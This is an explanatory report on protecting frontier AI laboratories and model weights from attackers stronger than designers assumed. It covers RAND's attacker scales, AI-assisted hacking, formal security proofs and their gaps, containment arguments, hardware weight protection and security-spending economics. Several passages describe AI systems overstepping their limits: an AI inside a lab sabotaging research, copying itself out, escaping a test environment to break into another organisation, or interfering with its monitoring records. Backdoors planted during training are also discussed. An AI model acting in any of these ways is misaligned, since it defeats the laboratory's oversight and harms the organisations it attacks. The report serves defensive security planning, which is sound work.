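# Securing AI Data Centers and Laboratories Against Attackers More Capable Than Their Designers Assumed

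## How security is designed around an assumed attacker

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI models, and of the laboratories and data centers that produce them, against theft, sabotage and misuse. A frontier laboratory is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that develops models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. It trains and runs those models in its own or a cloud provider's data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers. Security designers have to decide early which attackers to keep out, because protection that might stop an intelligence service costs far more than protection that stops only amateurs, and makes daily work much harder. AI is now good enough at hacking that an attacker using a capable AI system, or an AI system working inside the laboratory, may be stronger than the designers expected.

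### What a laboratory has to protect

The best-studied asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the policy research organization RAND, explains why a copy is worth so much to a thief. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model cost less than half a cent of computing per thousand tokens at 2024 prices (a token is a short word or a piece of one). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might work it out from the weights. A stolen copy also runs without the company's restrictions and monitoring. The weights' size helps the defender. A frontier model already filled terabytes of storage in 2024, so a laboratory can keep the weights on a few servers and watch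 for, or physically limit, large transfers.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. An insight can be in code, a slide deck and a researcher's head at once, and some of the most valuable ones are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight, but can then apply it to every later model.

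Training runs need protection from alteration as well as theft. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls secret interference with a system's development "tampering". A tamperer might plant a backdoor, which makes the finished model behave in a chosen way under certain conditions. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but they disagree about whether ordinary security measures would keep an attacker from doing the same to a laboratory's model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* says that altering finished weights can degrade a model or enable targeted attacks. Evaluation systems, which test what a model can do, are a less obvious target. If someone changed the tests or their scoring, the laboratory would decide whether to release models based on false results. An intruder could also misuse the laboratory's internal systems,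 such as its computing power, coding assistants and staff accounts.

RAND and Brass-Gershovich et al. both deal almost exclusively with theft, so their security ratings are a poor guide to how well a laboratory would withstand sabotage.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what that attacker can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises anyone writing one to specify the tools, skills and resources a successful attack would need. It also recommends stating how capable the different attackers are, from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are well-resourced teams, often working for states, that can stay in a network for years.

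Every defense makes assumptions about the attacker, even if nobody has written them down. A rule that two employees must approve any access to the weights works if the attacker does not control two employees. A policy of installing security updates within a week works if attackers need more than a week to exploit a flaw after its publication. An alarm that an analyst checks each morning works if nothing irreversible happens overnight. Designers choose a level of attacker to defend against because no network or building could withstand an attacker without limits, and the burden of protection rises steeply well before that point. For the top level of protection for algorithmic insights, for example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

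Problems start when designers forget which level of attacker they assumed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that when AI developers judge the risk that people will misuse a new model, they routinely leave their assumptions about those people implicit or inconsistent. When security designers do the same, nobody revisits the assumption as attackers improve.

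### RAND's scales of attackers and defenses

After interviewing security and AI experts, RAND defined five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) for attacking operations.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
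| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (or, for an insider, access) | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

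The figures are rough upper limits, and the budget covers only one operation. A state that already owns the tools pays far less per attack than the tools cost to develop, so RAND warned against using an attack's full cost to judge whether it is feasible.

Each operational capacity has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). From SL1 to SL4, a system can probably stop operations up to the matching capacity, so an SL3 system can probably stop operations up to OC3. RAND was more cautious about SL5, saying only that one could plausibly claim such a system stops most OC5 operations. It also judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. RAND's benchmarks include more independent layers of security at higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one layer still faces the rest.

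RAND put insiders in OC3, the same category as the criminal groups. An insider threat is harm from a person or AI system that already has legitimate access. RAND assumed that a human insider has much less money and expertise than a professional hacking group but makes up for it with access. It grouped the two because a robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ.

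RAND acknowledged that its scale is a simplification. Attackers vary in funding, skill, workforce, infrastructure and access, but the scale combines these into one number, and each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. This is fairly reasonable for human organizations, because labor costs money. At OC4, for example, a hundred people work for a year on $10 million, or $100,000 each, which is in the range of a skilled worker's pay. For AI systems, labor is much less closely tied to money.

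### Three ways to exceed the assumption

An attacker can be stronger than the designers assumed by putting more effort into known methods, using techniques the defenders don't know, or having better access. RAND's account of SL3 already includes all three. Designers must allow for an attacker who has spent more time studying the system than its developers have, who knows of software flaws that the defenders don't, or who is an insider.

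**More of the same** means familiar methods used faster, on a larger scale or at lower cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) could do a day of an experienced hacker's work for $10 of computing. A lone attacker with an OC2 budget of $10,000 could then buy a thousand working days, about what ten professionals put in over five months. That is as much labor as an OC3 attacker would have, and the agents could work around the clock.

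The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much spending more on computing improves AI agents' ability to carry out cyber attacks. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a corporate network and one of seven steps on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing used per attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

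AI can also make attackers at the bottom of the scale more capable. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no cyber expertise can solve a set of hacking challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They have less skill than even the OC1 description allows for. This is weak evidence about laboratories, because hacking challenges are simpler than a defended network. But RAND also thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will very soon be able to exploit many systems that lack the latest updates, if they cannot already.

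**Techniques the defenders do not know** are harder to plan for. The clearest example is a zero-day, a software flaw not yet known to the software's maker or the defenders. No update exists to fix it, and alarms tuned to known attacks may miss it. RAND expected capable attackers to hold several zero-days at a time and associated large stocks of them with states, which is one reason SL4 needs four layers. An AI system that found such flaws quickly could give a small group a similar stock. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep agent, which discovered a critical flaw in a widely used database engine, and a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, along with some they had not planted. Both systems were used for defense, but attackers could use the same capability.

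RAND assumed that security experts have missed entire methods of attack as well as individual flaws, and gave examples of state agencies that developed new methods years or decades before anyone else. A designer cannot list unknown methods in a threat model, so the best available response is to add layers of defense and hope that no single method defeats them all.

**Better access** can make up for a lack of the other two. For example, a coding assistant may be able to read most of a laboratory's code because its users find that convenient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a tool might show restricted material to employees who are not authorized to see it, and report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this. That leak would be accidental, but a more capable agent with the same permissions could combine an insider's access with a professional's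 hacking skill. OC3 has no entry for that combination, because its insiders have little skill and its skilled groups start outside the organization.

The scale is still useful, because RAND defined each level by comparison and offered the named groups only as examples. An AI-run operation as capable as ten professionals is therefore an OC3 operation, however little it costs and whoever runs it. But defenders can no longer infer the level from the attacker's payroll. Some operations will also fit no level well. An attacker might have the labor of a thousand people and the budget of an amateur, with no legal cover and nobody who could bribe a guard. Zhang's approach is more informative for such cases because it describes an attacker by six separate attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon.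 However, an engineer can build to "OC3" more easily than to a profile with six entries.

### Attackers outside and AI systems inside

An AI-equipped outsider is a person or organization that uses AI to break in. The outsider still starts with no access and has to get past logins, network barriers and locked doors. The main uncertainty is whether these defenses can stop faster, cheaper and more inventive attempts.

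An AI system inside the laboratory starts with whatever permissions the laboratory gave it. Developers may test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. They may also give it access to research code and computing power so that it can do useful work. It could do harm because it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or because an outsider has manipulated it through poisoned training data or malicious inputs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes AI systems that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the laboratory as "a distinct form of insider threat".

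Many protections against human insiders cannot be applied to an AI system, including the international travel rules, mandatory vacations and reporting of personal relationships that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for the upper levels. But a laboratory can in principle record everything an AI system reads and writes, and can cut its permissions or shut it down at any moment, which no employer could do with staff. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can review the records fast enough and whether the system can interfere with them.

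The line between outside and inside attackers can shift. An outsider who steals the weights of a capable AI system can use that system in the next attack. An inside system that escapes its test environment can become an outside attacker on another organization, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### Spending against an unknown attacker

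Strong protection has a long lead time, which is the time between deciding on a protection and having it working. The isolated, hardened facilities that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for their top level can take years to build and accredit. A laboratory that starts building one now must plan for attackers whose AI systems do not exist yet. RAND's estimates of what each kind of attacker could do were for 2024, and RAND expected that some of them might change substantially. The owner therefore faces capability uncertainty, which means not knowing how capable the attacker is now or will be during the life of the defense.

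Owners of frontier AI infrastructure have to decide how to spend on security without knowing how capable the next attacker will be. They could add a security margin, meaning more protection than the assumed attacker would require, but every addition costs money and slows research, and a margin against faster attacks may do nothing against unknown ones.

Several kinds of evidence bear on which attacker to assume. When cryptographers prove that a system is secure, they state exactly what the attacker must be unable to do. Economists have modeled how much a defender should spend. Nuclear plant operators and armed forces have long prepared for opponents whose strength they could not measure. The evidence on attacks that leave no public trace is mostly expert judgment. Direct measurements come from tests of AI systems' hacking ability and from red teams, which attack a system to test its defenses.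 Incidents show which assumptions have failed. Published standards, company policies and budgets show which attackers the laboratories are preparing for.

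## What formal proofs of security assume about the attacker

A formal threat model is one precise enough to use in a mathematical proof. It lists every action the attacker can take and states the property to protect, such as that the attacker never learns a certain message. The proof shows that no combination of the listed actions breaks the property. RAND's scale describes attackers by their staff, time and money, but many formal models leave these out. The same proof can therefore hold against a lone amateur, an intelligence service and an AI system far more capable than either, as long as none of them can do anything missing from the list.

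### An attacker who controls the network

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) sets out a model that researchers still use. It covers protocols in which two users exchange a fixed sequence of messages to pass on a secret. Each user has an encryption function E, which anyone can look up and apply, and a decryption function D, which only that user knows. The two cancel out, so D(E(M)) gives back the message M.

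The attacker, whom Dolev and Yao call the saboteur, can obtain and alter any message on the network. The saboteur is also a legitimate user who can start conversations with others and receive messages from them. But the model treats encryption as unbreakable, so the saboteur cannot decrypt messages encrypted for other users. The saboteur also cannot tamper with the directory of encryption functions.

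Anything the saboteur does to an intercepted message amounts to applying one of these functions or getting another user to apply one, so an attack is a string of operations. A protocol is secure if no such string reduces one of its messages to the bare secret. A proof of security covers every possible string, including those nobody would think of trying, so it holds however ingenious the attacker is. Dolev and Yao made the definition deliberately pessimistic by counting a protocol as insecure even if an attack works only when another user happens to start a conversation.

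"On the Security of Public Key Protocols" gives an exact test for protocols in which users only encrypt and decrypt. Such a protocol is secure if and only if the opening message has at least one layer of encryption and no user, when composing a reply, applies their own decryption function without also applying their own encryption function. Intuition is less reliable than such a test. In one of the paper's examples, a two-message exchange was insecure, and putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text made it provably secure. Adding another layer of encryption then made it insecure again.

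### Limits on computing work

No practical encryption is unbreakable in the sense Dolev and Yao assumed, because an attacker can always try every key. Computational security instead requires that any attacking program that runs for at most *t* steps succeeds with a probability of at most ε, for chosen values of *t* and ε. Cryptographers usually prove this by reduction, which means showing how to turn any program that breaks the scheme into one that solves a hard mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, with little additional work. The scheme is therefore secure if no attacker can solve that problem in about *t* steps.

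The amount of computation needed to try every key hardly depends on the attacker's intelligence. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. A smarter attacker might get a million such machines, but would still need about eleven million years.

The claim that no shortcut exists is much more vulnerable to a highly capable attacker. *Governable AI* (2025) argues that, as long as the underlying assumptions remain valid, cryptographic guarantees hold whatever the adversary's intelligence, and even an infinitely intelligent AI could only search through the keys. The argument depends mostly on that condition. The main evidence that a problem is hard is that many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed. If a fast method exists, a more intelligent attacker is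 more likely to find it.

The one-time pad, a kind of encryption, needs no such assumption. The sender combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and never uses that key again. Claude Shannon proved that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message's content, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. But a laboratory that encrypted terabytes of weights this way would have to keep terabytes of key secret instead.

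All these proofs assume that the key stays secret, which depends on people and equipment as well as mathematics. They hold even if the attacker knows the design. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow this principle do not have to guess how much of the design an attacker knows. It suits AI laboratories well, because a coding agent working inside one may have read most of the design already. It is less helpful for protecting algorithmic insights, because the know-how is itself the secret.

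### Hardness assumptions under attack by AI

In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* cited the absence of AI successes at the main cryptography conferences as a sign that cryptographers did not consider AI a viable way to attack algorithms, but this assessment was out of date about four months later.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, whereas earlier finds had been implementation mistakes. One result weakened HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) says the attack cut the estimated strength of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108. Each bit doubles the work, so the attack takes about a million times less work than the designers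 intended, but it is still impractical. The other result improved an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. It does not threaten the full cipher. Aumasson thought the lack of a stronger result was perhaps more significant.

A result from November weakened one such assumption without breaking any system. Large enough quantum computers, if engineers can build them, would break much of the encryption now in use, so the US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" replacements. Some of these rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a quantum method for certain lattice problems, and the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s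 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, estimated that using the method to attack even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. The group expected the method to improve but did not know whether the improvements would matter in practice.

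Systems in current use may be worse off. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and NIST (2026) remains confident in those standards, but it called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because of AI's progress. As the companies pointed out, the weaknesses have always existed, so any proof that assumed their absence has always guaranteed less security than its readers thought.

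AI systems have also found errors in how cryptographic schemes are built on their hardness assumptions. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested models on 191 tasks against real cryptographic designs, and one model's attack exposed a previously unreported mistake in a published security proof. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to generate and test possible attacks before human review, and found eight published constructions that fail at their stated settings or fall short of their claims. In each case, the underlying problem could be as hard as ever, but the construction built on it did not deliver what its designers claimed.

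### Proved systems that failed outside their models

A proof can also be correct and still leave a system open to attack. For more than a decade, WPA2 was the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks. It begins with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which a device and an access point agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could expose traffic that WPA2 should have protected, without learning the key.

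The 2005 theorem was correct, but it covered the handshake in which the two sides agree on a key, not how a device then puts that key into use. A separate proof for the encryption assumed that a counter would never repeat under the same key, which holds only if the device installs each key only once. The handshake did not guarantee this condition, and neither proof covered the handshake and encryption together. Device makers issued updates to enforce the condition. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built a more detailed model that included key installation, the counters and several other parts of the standard, and proved that the corrected protocol was secure within that model.

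seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the project took some 20 person-years, including work on tools. Later proofs showed that the kernel can also keep programs apart, so that one cannot read another's data or pass it information through the channels in the model.

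In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws through which a program could learn secrets from timing effects inside the processor. The proofs for the seL4 kernel did not cover these effects because they relied on a description of the processor that omitted caches and other hidden state affecting how long an operation takes. In effect, they assumed that this state could not reveal secrets. The developers had openly excluded timing from their guarantees, but protecting affected Intel processors still required new kernel code.

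Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) designed "time protection" for seL4, in which the kernel divides up hidden processor state between programs or resets it when switching between them. Sison, Buckley and colleagues (2023) added an abstract version of that state to a formal model and proved what an operating system must do to close the timing channels. Time protection works only if the processor lets the kernel control all the relevant state, and many commercial processors do not.

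### The argument that nobody can guarantee containment

Researchers could later repair the gaps in WPA2 and seL4. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues more generally that no procedure can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent program, one far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Strict containment would require working out in advance what the program will do, but it could include any program that a computer can run, and its input could be as complex as the world.

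Their argument is a reduction, like the proofs in cryptography, but here the conclusion is that a procedure cannot exist:

1. Suppose that someone has a procedure that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any harmless calculation. Write a new program that carries out the calculation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
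3. The new program does harm if and only if the calculation finishes. The procedure would therefore reveal whether any given calculation finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. The supposed harm-detecting procedure therefore cannot exist.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. The calculation in step 2 can be a routine search for a number with some unusual property, and the same argument rules out a perfect detector of computer viruses. Security companies still sell virus scanners because imperfect detectors are useful.

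Nor does a result about all programs show that any particular restricted system is insecure. A laboratory could refuse to run anything that its checker cannot prove safe. The checker would reject many harmless programs, but Turing's theorem allows it to be right about every program it accepts. A laboratory can also prove something about the container and leave the program inside unexamined. Suppose that the only link out of a research cluster provably carries at most 10 megabytes a day. Copying two terabytes of weights through it would take over 500 years, whatever program was trying. (The figures are only illustrative, and a cluster that serves customers could not work this way.)

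Alfonseca and colleagues still have a point about harm in the broad sense. A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights, but 10 megabytes is more than enough for a persuasive message or a short algorithmic insight. Engineers can prove that a link enforces the limit, but they can't prove that the text it carries is harmless because they have no comparable definition of "harmless text".

### Verified software in AI infrastructure

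*Containment Verification* (2026) presents a method for proving that the software around an AI system never lets a forbidden action through. It models the AI system as a source of arbitrary actions, and a computer checks the proof. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the AI system's training or capabilities. But it covers only actions that pass through the modeled interface, so it would not help if the AI system exploited a flaw in the underlying operating system. The paper notes that engineers normally audit ordinary sandboxes instead of formally verifying them.

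*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) addresses part of that lower layer by proposing to check sandbox infrastructure with Z3, an automated reasoning tool, before a laboratory deploys a model. The checks would cover known classes of arithmetic error, which is much less than the full correctness proved for seL4.

The main objection to formally verifying more of a system has been the labor it takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes formal verification as labor-intensive and hard to apply to complex software or hardware. The seL4 proof needed more than 20 lines for each line of code, and at that rate it was never realistic to verify a whole data center by hand.

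AI may be changing this, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A small, trusted checker can verify a proof from an untrusted AI system. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified software without human review of the code. One program, a checker for the answers of automated reasoning tools, was as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build language-model serving software that has computer-checked guarantees. The British research agency ARIA funds it, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". One aim is to stop customers whose queries share a chip from interfering with one another.

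*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as for correct software, so its design prevents them from changing the specifications. Users must still trust the kernels, the compilers that translate code for the processor, a few programs that read input, and the specifications themselves. A wrong specification may be the worst of these, since the proof will succeed even though the system does the wrong thing. WPA2, for example, had a security flaw even though its proof contained no error.

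Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* for verifying the most valuable parts anyway. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank security priorities, and formal verification came ninth in importance. They suggest projects such as provable limits on how much data an AI agent can send out, and monitoring systems that provably keep complete records. They accept that verification cannot remove all risks. The paper discloses that some of them have a commercial interest in the agenda. One co-founded a company whose products fit the paper's recommendations on overseeing AI agents, including the one on formal verification. The ranking is best read as informed opinion about what to build, since it contains no evidence of how well these systems would resist an attack.

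### Hardware-enforced protection of weights

Encryption protects stored weights, but conventional processors have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model in an isolated area of the processor, which should keep its contents hidden even from the data center's administrators. The hardware can also give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code is running. Gekker and colleagues report that the experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, and that AI companies and cloud providers are already working on it together.

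These isolated areas may not be enough to protect the weights from the strongest attackers. According to the same paper, engineers did not build them to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, and even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components. A flaw in any one component can expose the weights.

The paper's more ambitious proposal, ranked eighth, is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside. Other machines could send it inputs and receive outputs, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. It would also have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, so there would be much less to attack, and engineers might be able to formally verify its critical properties. Such verification is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

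Nobody has built such a module, and a complete one is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against state-level attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. The designers aim to keep the loss of performance below about 10%. One proposed version stores the weights in memory that can be written only once. That would rule out training inside the module, so the laboratory would need to protect the weights some other way until training was over.

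Even if the hardware were perfect, an attacker who can query the model may be able to copy much of what it can do by training another model to imitate its answers. To counter this, Gekker and colleagues suggest making outputs less detailed, adding noise to them and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. Decades of research support the much simpler devices that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys, but no equivalent research exists for AI models.

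### What a proof can promise against a smarter attacker

If a proof is correct, an attacker limited to what its model allows gains nothing from more effort. A thousand AI agents could search a verified component for years without finding a flaw of the kind the proof excludes. Testing doesn't give this assurance, because the attacker may look harder than the tester did. This difference matters more as AI gets better at finding software flaws.

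Formal proofs cover some unknown techniques but not others. A Dolev-Yao proof covers any new sequence of permitted operations, but not a new method of breaking the encryption. A proof about a kernel covers unknown ways of misusing its commands, but not an unmodeled effect in the processor. An attacker with better access can defeat the proof altogether by obtaining a key or changing the specification.

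A proof also does not show how hard it would be to bypass. Even if breaking the mathematics might take a discovery that is a century away, a well-written email might trick the administrator who holds the key into handing it over. An owner therefore cannot translate "formally verified" into one of RAND's security levels without assessing every assumption behind the proof.

Owners can avoid depending on a single assumption. CIRG recommends combining two encryption schemes that rely on unrelated mathematical problems, so that an attacker would have to break both. It also recommends building systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme that fails. It wants NIST to standardize more varied designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient, so that owners would have a replacement ready.

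## Economic models of how much to spend on security

Even when a proof can show that an attacker has no way through one component of a system, the owner must decide how much to spend on other protections, such as monitoring, staff vetting and guarded buildings, where more spending makes a breach less likely but seldom impossible. Economists have modeled this decision since the early 2000s, mostly for ordinary companies and hackers. Their models are still useful for AI laboratories because they show what the right amount of spending depends on and how it changes when the attacker gets stronger.

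### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed the model that most later work builds on. A firm decides, once, how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information. The decision involves four quantities:

- *L* is the potential loss, meaning the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.
- *v* is the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra.
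- *z* is the extra spending.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent *z*.

With no extra spending, the firm's expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers it to *S(z, v)L*, so the net benefit is [*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum reduces it to zero. The firm should therefore keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. The best amount *z\** satisfies −*S_z(z\*, v)L* = 1, where *S_z* is the rate at which the breach probability *S* changes with spending. If even the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

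Calculating how much to spend requires a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb analyzed two families of formulas, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is.

The first family is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, with α above zero and β at least 1. The best amount to spend is *z\** = [(*v*βα*L*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α, or zero if that is negative. Once any spending is worthwhile, the best amount always rises with the information's vulnerability.

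In the second family, *S* = *v*^(α*z*+1), very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect, so the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability at first, then falls back to zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if *v* lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. They also describe a firm trying to sell a business unit, where so many people could leak the news that even mild secrecy may cost more than it is worth.

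### A worked example with a stronger attacker

Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of a model's weights would cost a laboratory $1 billion and that someone is certain to try, so *L* is $1 billion. With β = 1, the first family gives *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), and the best amount to spend is (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α. Spending 1/α halves the probability of a breach.

| Vulnerability (*v*) | α per dollar | Cost of halving the probability | Best spending | Probability of a breach afterwards |
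|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10⁻⁷ | $10 million | $35 million | 4.5% |
| 80% | 10⁻⁷ | $10 million | $79 million | 8.9% |
| 80% | 10⁻⁸ | $100 million | $183 million | 28% |
| 80% | 10⁻⁹ | $1 billion | Nothing | 80% |

A stronger attacker can change the best amount to spend in two ways. It can be more likely to get through the existing defenses, which raises *v*. Each dollar then prevents more loss, and the best amount rises from $35 million to $79 million. It can also be harder to stop with the same kind of spending, which lowers α. When α falls to 10⁻⁸, the laboratory should spend even more, because there is still a lot of loss to prevent and preventing it takes more money. As α falls further, the best amount peaks at $200 million, then drops to zero before α reaches 10⁻⁹, where the first dollar would save only 80 cents.

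Whether a laboratory should spend more on a given defense as attackers get stronger depends on how well that defense still works. Even if the best amount to spend on one defense is zero, the money may do more good on another. For example, a physical limit on how much data can leave a building does not get weaker as attackers get smarter, unless they find a way around it.

An error in α can make a laboratory badly misjudge its risk of a breach. A laboratory that assumed α was 10⁻⁷ would spend $79 million and expect a breach probability of about 9%. If α were actually 10⁻⁹, the probability at that spending would be 74%.

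### The 37% rule and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss *vL*. It is usually well below that. In the first family with β = 1, the maximum is 25%, and the $183 million in the example is 23% of an expected loss of $800 million.

They left open whether the rule held for other formulas. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it does whenever *S* is "log-convex" in spending, which means that no dollar cuts the remaining probability of a breach by a larger percentage than the dollar before it did. The proof is short:

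1. Let *p\** be the probability of a breach that remains at the best amount *z\**. The last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it reduces the remaining expected loss, *p\*L*, by the fraction 1/(*p\*L*).
2. Every earlier dollar reduced the expected loss by at least that fraction. Write *u* for *z\**/(*p\*L*). All the spending together must then have shrunk the expected loss by a factor of at least e^*u*, so *vL* is at least *p\*L* × e^*u*.
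3. It follows that *z\**/(*vL*) is at most *u* × e^(−*u*). This expression is largest when *u* = 1, where it equals 1/e.

Lelarge expects log-convexity because the chances of getting past independent protections multiply. If two layers each let through one attack in ten, together they let through one in a hundred. A firm that buys the best-value layers first gets a smaller percentage reduction in successful attacks from each further dollar. But the argument fails if one technique can defeat several layers at once, which is a serious possibility when the attacker knows methods the defenders don't.

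Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that break the rule, in which a firm can buy complete safety for a price *b*, and *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for any spending *z* up to *b*. Willemson showed that such a formula, slightly adjusted to fit Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, can justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing a technical condition on the curve's smoothness raises the limit to almost 100%. When *k* is close to 1, for example, each dollar removes about the same amount of risk until none is left, so if complete safety costs slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should buy nearly all of it.

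Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples to Gordon and Loeb's rule, which dropped the assumption of steadily diminishing returns. In one, returns follow an S-shaped curve, so the first dollars achieve little. That seems realistic for some of the strongest protections, since isolating a facility only partway adds little security. Gordon and Loeb themselves noted that their rule holds only if there are no new fixed costs.

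According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), Baryshnikov proved the 37% rule in full generality in 2012. But the proof cannot cover every formula that Gordon and Loeb's assumptions allow, because Willemson's adjusted formula satisfies those assumptions and breaks the rule.

The Gordon-Loeb model also assumes a fixed probability of attack, with no opponent making decisions. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker who chooses how much to invest. The defender's optimal investment can then jump from "all in" to nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes, and it can be as high as the whole potential loss. For broad ranges of vulnerability, a defender who follows the original model will invest too little.

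For these reasons, 37% is a poor ceiling for a frontier laboratory's security budget. Gordon and Loeb did not intend it as one, and they excluded national assets and catastrophic losses because they assumed a risk-neutral firm, which treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to losing $10 million for certain. If losing $1 billion would ruin a firm, it should pay more than $10 million to avoid the risk. They also acknowledged that no simple procedure can estimate how likely an attack is or how likely it is to succeed.

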